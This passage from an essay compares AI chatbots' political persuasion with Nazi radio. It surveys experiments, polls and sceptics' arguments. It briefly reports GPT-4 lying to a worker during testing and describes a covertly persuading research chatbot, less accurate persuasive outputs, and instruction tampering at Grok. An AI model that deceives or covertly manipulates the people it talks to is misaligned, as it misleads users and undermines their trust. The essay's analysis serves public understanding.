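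Klaassen argues that new media take a few years to transform politics and that democracies will survive only if they rebuild shared ways of establishing facts. Her examples suggest that politicians at least can catch up. In 2016 people shared Donald Trump's posts five times as often as Hillary Clinton's, but the left has since learned to use the same platforms, as New York's mayor Zohran Mamdani did with great success. The Weimar Republic used radio against the Nazis with some success before they inherited its stations, so it did not simply adapt too late. Germany is therefore a much better example of a medium being captured than of irresistible persuasion or a democracy that ignored a new medium.

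### Objections to Harari

*Yuval Noah Harari's latest book constructs entire dystopian futures*, a review in The Spectator, argues that Harari builds his dystopias on "the flimsiest of foundations". It says that experts generally give Facebook a smaller part in the Myanmar massacres than he does, and that Facebook's refusals to change its recommendation system or hire enough moderators were human decisions. Barcelona City Council's reviewer objects that AI is a tool without intentions and can do nothing until people give it a goal. The reviewer adds that humanity has managed nuclear risks for nearly eight decades and should manage those of AI too. That record is less reassuring given that, according to The Spectator, the world came within minutes of nuclear annihilation more than once.

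Harari anticipated the point about human decisions. He replies that soldiers don't choose their genes or write their orders, yet still make their own decisions, and that algorithms likewise learn things no engineer programmed. He also puts most of the blame for Myanmar on people, including Wirathu and the generals. Much of the disagreement is about the word "decision", since both sides accept that software found the way to reach a goal set by managers.

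The Spectator has the better case on responsibility, though, and Harari's own evidence supports it. He reports that Facebook was still automatically playing videos by the monk Wirathu in 2020, after his role had drawn worldwide condemnation. By then the managers could no longer claim not to know what their software was promoting.

The objection that AI is only a tool weakens Harari's warning about losing control more than his warning about surveillance. A dictator who wants to search his citizens' messages does not need an AI with its own aims, and an obedient tool would suit him better. Losing control does require AI to act in ways its owners did not intend, but it can do so without choosing its own goals. When GPT-4 lied to the worker, it was pursuing the goal its testers had given it.

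## Does AI persuade and concentrate control as radio did?

In experiments, AI chatbots now change political opinions more than expert human persuaders do. Whether chatbots could give anyone the power that radio gave the Nazis also depends on how many people discuss politics with them and who controls their answers.

### How persuasive are chatbots?

Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025), in *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, had 76,977 British adults discuss politics with one of 19 language models, the software behind chatbots. The conversations covered 707 issues. Participants rated their agreement with a policy out of 100 before and after, and the researchers compared them with people who had no conversation. A conversation of about nine minutes moved opinion by 9.4 points on average. Conversations were also 41 to 52 per cent more persuasive than a 200-word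 message written by the same model, which suggests chatbots have an advantage over any one-way medium.

When the researchers told a model to supply facts and evidence, it moved opinion by 10.6 points, against 8.3 when they told it only to be as persuasive as possible. Fitting the argument to the individual user added less than half a point on average. This suggests that tailoring propaganda to personal data, one of the psychiatrist Joseph Pierre's worries, matters less than one might expect.

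Training for persuasion also increased the effect. The researchers used 56,283 conversations to train a second model to predict which reply would persuade the user most. At each turn the chatbot drafted at least 12 replies, and the second model picked one. This raised the effect of Llama 3.1 8B, a small model that anyone can download, from about 6 points to about 9. That made it at least as persuasive as the August 2024 version of GPT-4o, a much larger OpenAI model.

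The most persuasive versions tended to be less accurate. When told to rely on facts, the March 2025 version of GPT-4o made accurate claims 62 per cent of the time, compared with 78 per cent under other instructions. The falsehoods were probably a by-product and not a cause of the persuasion, because telling a model to invent information did not make it more persuasive.

Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, then tested newer models against competitive debaters and professional canvassers. The 56 debaters included four world champions. They chose the issues, were paid for about eight hours of research and competed for prizes of up to £1,000. The canvassers came from a British fundraising firm and had typically held about 10,000 persuasive conversations in their careers. Everyone argued by text, and participants were not told whether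 they were talking to a person or a machine.

| Persuader | Shift in agreement (points out of 100) | AI's lead (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Members of the public | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| Best performers in a persuasion tournament | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 9.7 | 4.1 |

The AI won mainly by saying more. It wrote 294 words per reply in under a second, while the debaters took 95 seconds to write 54. When the researchers held it to human length and speed, its checkable claims fell from about 37 per conversation to about 12, and it did no better than the coached debaters. Participants' sense that the other side had lied was almost unrelated to how many of its claims were false.

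In the final experiment, people talked to a canvasser or to Claude Opus 4.6, an Anthropic model, and could then give any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. Compared with a chat about something else, talking to a canvasser raised the average donation by 6.6 pence, and talking to the AI raised it by 21.3 pence.

Most of these effects wore off. Five to ten months later, the AI's effect on political attitudes had shrunk from 12.9 points to 1.9. After about four and a half months, neither the AI nor the canvassers had a detectable effect on a new decision to donate.

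### Eight weeks of covert argument

Participants in those trials had agreed to discuss a set subject for pay. Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, tested something closer to everyday use. They randomly assigned 3,160 people to three groups. The first used a chatbot that covertly argued against their view of an economic policy whenever the topic came up. The second used an ordinary chatbot, and the third used an ordinary chatbot and then had one openly persuasive conversation.

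Eight weeks of covert argument moved opinion by the equivalent of 1 percentage point on a yes-or-no policy question, while the single open conversation moved it by 21 points. On a finer scale, the gap is smaller but still about tenfold (0.034 standard deviations against 0.36).

The covert chatbot reached people who had come for something else, as Nazi stations did by mixing politics with music. But a radio programmer could interrupt a concert for a speech, while this chatbot had to wait for the user to bring up the policy. A chatbot that raised the policy itself might have persuaded more people, or driven them away. The experiment also covered only one policy, and people may hold their views on other policies more or less firmly.

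### Why the figures do not match radio's

These results are not directly comparable with the persuasion rates for German radio, which measure changed votes. Average agreement could shift by ten points because everybody moved slightly, even if nobody would vote differently.

The nearest equivalent comes from the contest between the AI and human persuaders, including the debaters. Among people who at first opposed the policy, 48 per cent supported it after talking to the AI, compared with 24 to 34 per cent after talking to the groups of humans. These figures are still not persuasion rates, because they include people who would have changed their answer anyway when asked a second time.

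The timing also differs. Most of the AI results were measured minutes after one conversation, whereas German voters had heard at least five weeks of broadcasts before they went to the polls.

The trials also largely remove the choice of whether to listen. Jungherr and Rauchfleisch (2026) point out in *The Hidden Costs of AI-Mediated Political Outreach* that most research on AI persuasion studies "enforced exposure". Paid participants can leave an experiment, but few do. The German estimates, by contrast, are based on who had a radio, so they include people who switched off the speeches. The laboratory figures therefore measure how well a chatbot persuades people once it has their attention, and would overstate its effect on a whole population.

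### How many people ask chatbots about politics?

In an AP-NORC poll of October 2026, 21 per cent of US adults said they had used or planned to use AI to learn about a candidate or ballot issue. Germany had about 25 radio licences per 100 households in April 1933. At first sight, the two audiences are similar in relative size.

The comparison overstates AI's reach. *Few Americans Say They Are Asking AI Chatbots for 2026 Election Information* (Van Green, 2026) reports a survey from the same month in which only 8 per cent of US adults were using chatbots for election information. The AP-NORC figure is probably higher because it includes people who only planned to use AI, and covers AI in general rather than chatbots alone. A local news report on the survey, *Pew finds 8% of U.S. adults use AI chatbots for election information* (2026), adds that 40 per cent of these users wanted suggestions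 on how to choose whom to vote for. That is about 3 per cent of adults (0.40 × 8).

Use of chatbots for news is growing, though. *AI 챗봇 선거 정보, 틀린 답보다 빠진 답이 문제다* (Lee, 2026), a Korean blog post about chatbots and elections, cites an international survey in which 10 per cent of people used chatbots for news every week. In South Korea, the figure had doubled in a year to 14 per cent.

AI summaries in search results already reach far more people. 77 per cent of US adults come across them at least sometimes, according to *Americans Increasingly Say They See AI Summaries in Search Results* (Eddy, 2026). They are more like broadcasting, because people see them without asking for them and a few companies produce them for everyone. They are also short and mostly one-way, so they probably lack much of the persuasive power of a conversation.

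### Do rival sources cancel each other out?

Before the March 1933 election, political programmes on German radio favoured one side. Americans who ask a chatbot about an election have plenty of other sources. In a May 2026 poll by Change Research, reported in *Who's Asking AI About the 2026 Election?*, 15 per cent of respondents said they were likely to use a chatbot to learn about candidates, compared with 68 per cent for news articles and 62 per cent for conversations with friends, family or colleagues. In the Pew survey, 71 per cent of those who asked a chatbot about the election wanted to verify something they had heard or read elsewhere.

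Corrections can undo AI persuasion. In Costello, Pelrine and colleagues' *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained* (2026), 3,996 Americans discussed a conspiracy theory they were unsure about with a chatbot. The researchers told the chatbot to argue for the theory with some participants and against it with others, and it persuaded people in both directions. Later corrections reversed the effect on people whose belief in a theory the chatbot had increased.

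But the researchers made sure these people received a correction. In ordinary life, someone has to notice the false claim, and the correction has to reach the person who was told it. Two campaigns with equally good chatbots might cancel each other out nationally while each still won over the people only it had reached.

### The case against alarm

Some researchers think the danger is exaggerated. In *Don't Panic (Yet)*, Simon and Altay (2025) argue that AI mattered much less in the 2024 elections than people had predicted, and less than politicians' own willingness to lie. They say that voters' party loyalties and social circumstances outweigh AI content, that campaigns struggle to reach people who have so much else to read, and that tailoring messages to individuals adds little. They also stress that political persuasion is usually weak, citing a 2017 review by Joshua Kalla and David Broockman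 that put the average effect of campaign contact and advertising on Americans' choice of candidate in general elections at zero.

Later results have weakened the argument that AI will fail because advertising does. In *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models*, Chen, Kalla and Le (2026) tested seven leading models on 19,145 people and found the models more persuasive than standard campaign advertisements. Kalla also co-wrote the review that found no effect, so he is unlikely to exaggerate what campaigns can do.

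Chatbots can shift people's preferences between candidates as well as their views on policy. *AI chatbots are reshaping political persuasion*, from the American think tank AEI, describes an experiment in which likely Trump voters talked for about six minutes to a chatbot that favoured Kamala Harris. They moved 3.9 points towards her on a 100-point scale, about four times the average effect of the advertisements researchers tested in 2016 and 2020.

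The sceptics' points about attention and tailoring have held up better. The covert experiment found little effect when people hadn't sat down for a political argument, and the trials of personalisation found gains of less than a point. *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don't panic, yet* (Simon, 2026) accepts that AI can persuade but argues that getting people's attention is harder.

Simon also cites *A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose* (Chen, Kalla and colleagues, 2025), which estimates that persuading one voter costs $48 to $75 with a chatbot and $100 by traditional methods. The estimates include the cost of reaching people and account for whether they receive a message as well as whether they accept it. That is a useful saving for a campaign, but it would not transform politics by itself.

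In *Where is all the AI persuasion?*, Tadepalli (2026) goes further, arguing that there is no evidence of large effects outside experiments even though every campaign and intelligence agency can now use these models. This is a fair challenge to the most dramatic predictions, but smaller effects are very hard to detect. Economists did not measure radio's effect on the German vote until some 80 years later. Campaigns have also only begun to use the technology. According to CBS News' *Campaign texts, now powered by AI* (2026), they are still experimenting with AI text messages and only sometimes use them to persuade.

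Simon and Altay write about democracies and leave dictatorships aside. Their reassurance therefore doesn't extend to a situation like Germany's after January 1933.

### Could someone turn a chatbot overnight?

As a technical matter, a company could change a chatbot's politics faster than the Nazis changed those of radio. Goebbels and his colleagues had to replace staff and reorganise stations, while a developer can change the instructions or training of a model that millions of people share. Costello and colleagues reversed the direction of a chatbot's persuasion by changing its instructions. They also found that telling it to give only accurate information made it much less effective at promoting conspiracy theories, and that OpenAI's GPT-5.2 refused almost entirely to promote them.

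Even an ordinary update can have large effects. The August 2024 and March 2025 versions of GPT-4o were about the same size but differed in the training OpenAI gave them after their initial training. In Hackenburg and colleagues' 2025 trials, the newer version was 3.5 points more persuasive, and its share of accurate claims was 12.5 percentage points lower. Nothing suggests that OpenAI intended either change, but a company could deliberately make similar ones.

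The content of a chatbot's replies can also change quickly. In May 2025 Grok, the chatbot of Elon Musk's company xAI, began bringing up "white genocide" in South Africa in reply to unrelated questions. Users noticed almost at once because the replies were so out of place. xAI blamed an unauthorised change to the chatbot's instructions.

Subtler changes, especially omissions, would be harder to notice. Lee describes a 2026 audit by the American group States United in which ChatGPT made no factual errors about elections but left out the list of candidates in 88.9 per cent of its answers about who was running for governor. A company that wanted to favour one side could leave out such information deliberately, though this case was not propaganda.

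China's government has set limits on generative AI from the beginning, much as it does for newspapers and television, so it does not need a sudden takeover. Its rules, in force since 2023, require services to uphold "core socialist values", and Chinese chatbots such as DeepSeek's refuse to discuss the Tiananmen Square massacre of 1989.

In a democracy with several competing chatbots, a government would have to win over or coerce several companies. The Nazis had it easier because the Weimar Republic had already centralised German radio. Users can also switch to another chatbot, and anyone can download and run some of the models. The improved version of Llama shows that a government could not keep persuasive AI to itself, though extremists could use such a model as easily as the government's democratic opponents could.

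Suspicion offers some protection against AI persuasion. DiGiuseppe and Robison (2026) had 2,144 Americans discuss a mistaken belief about economic policy with ChatGPT. A short warning that the chatbot was biased against the participant's party made it 28 per cent less persuasive. The warning worked against a chatbot that was correcting a mistake, so politicians could use the same tactic to discredit accurate answers.

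Hackenburg and colleagues' 2026 paper points to another danger that competition between campaigns would not remove. If all sides rely on the same few models, the companies that own them can decide which positions the models will argue for. Equal access for the campaigns would then increase the owners' influence.

### What the trials do not test

None of these trials tests signalling. The participants talked in private to a chatbot that could not reward or punish them, and the researchers asked them only what they believed or how much they would give.

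A state could still use a chatbot to send signals. A citizen who asks about a massacre and gets a refusal may learn which questions are dangerous, even if they learn nothing about the massacre. If the state records who asked, the refusal may also work as a threat. But a chatbot is worse than a factory loudspeaker for displaying strength in public, because each user sees only their own conversation and cannot tell whether anyone else has heard the same thing and kept quiet.
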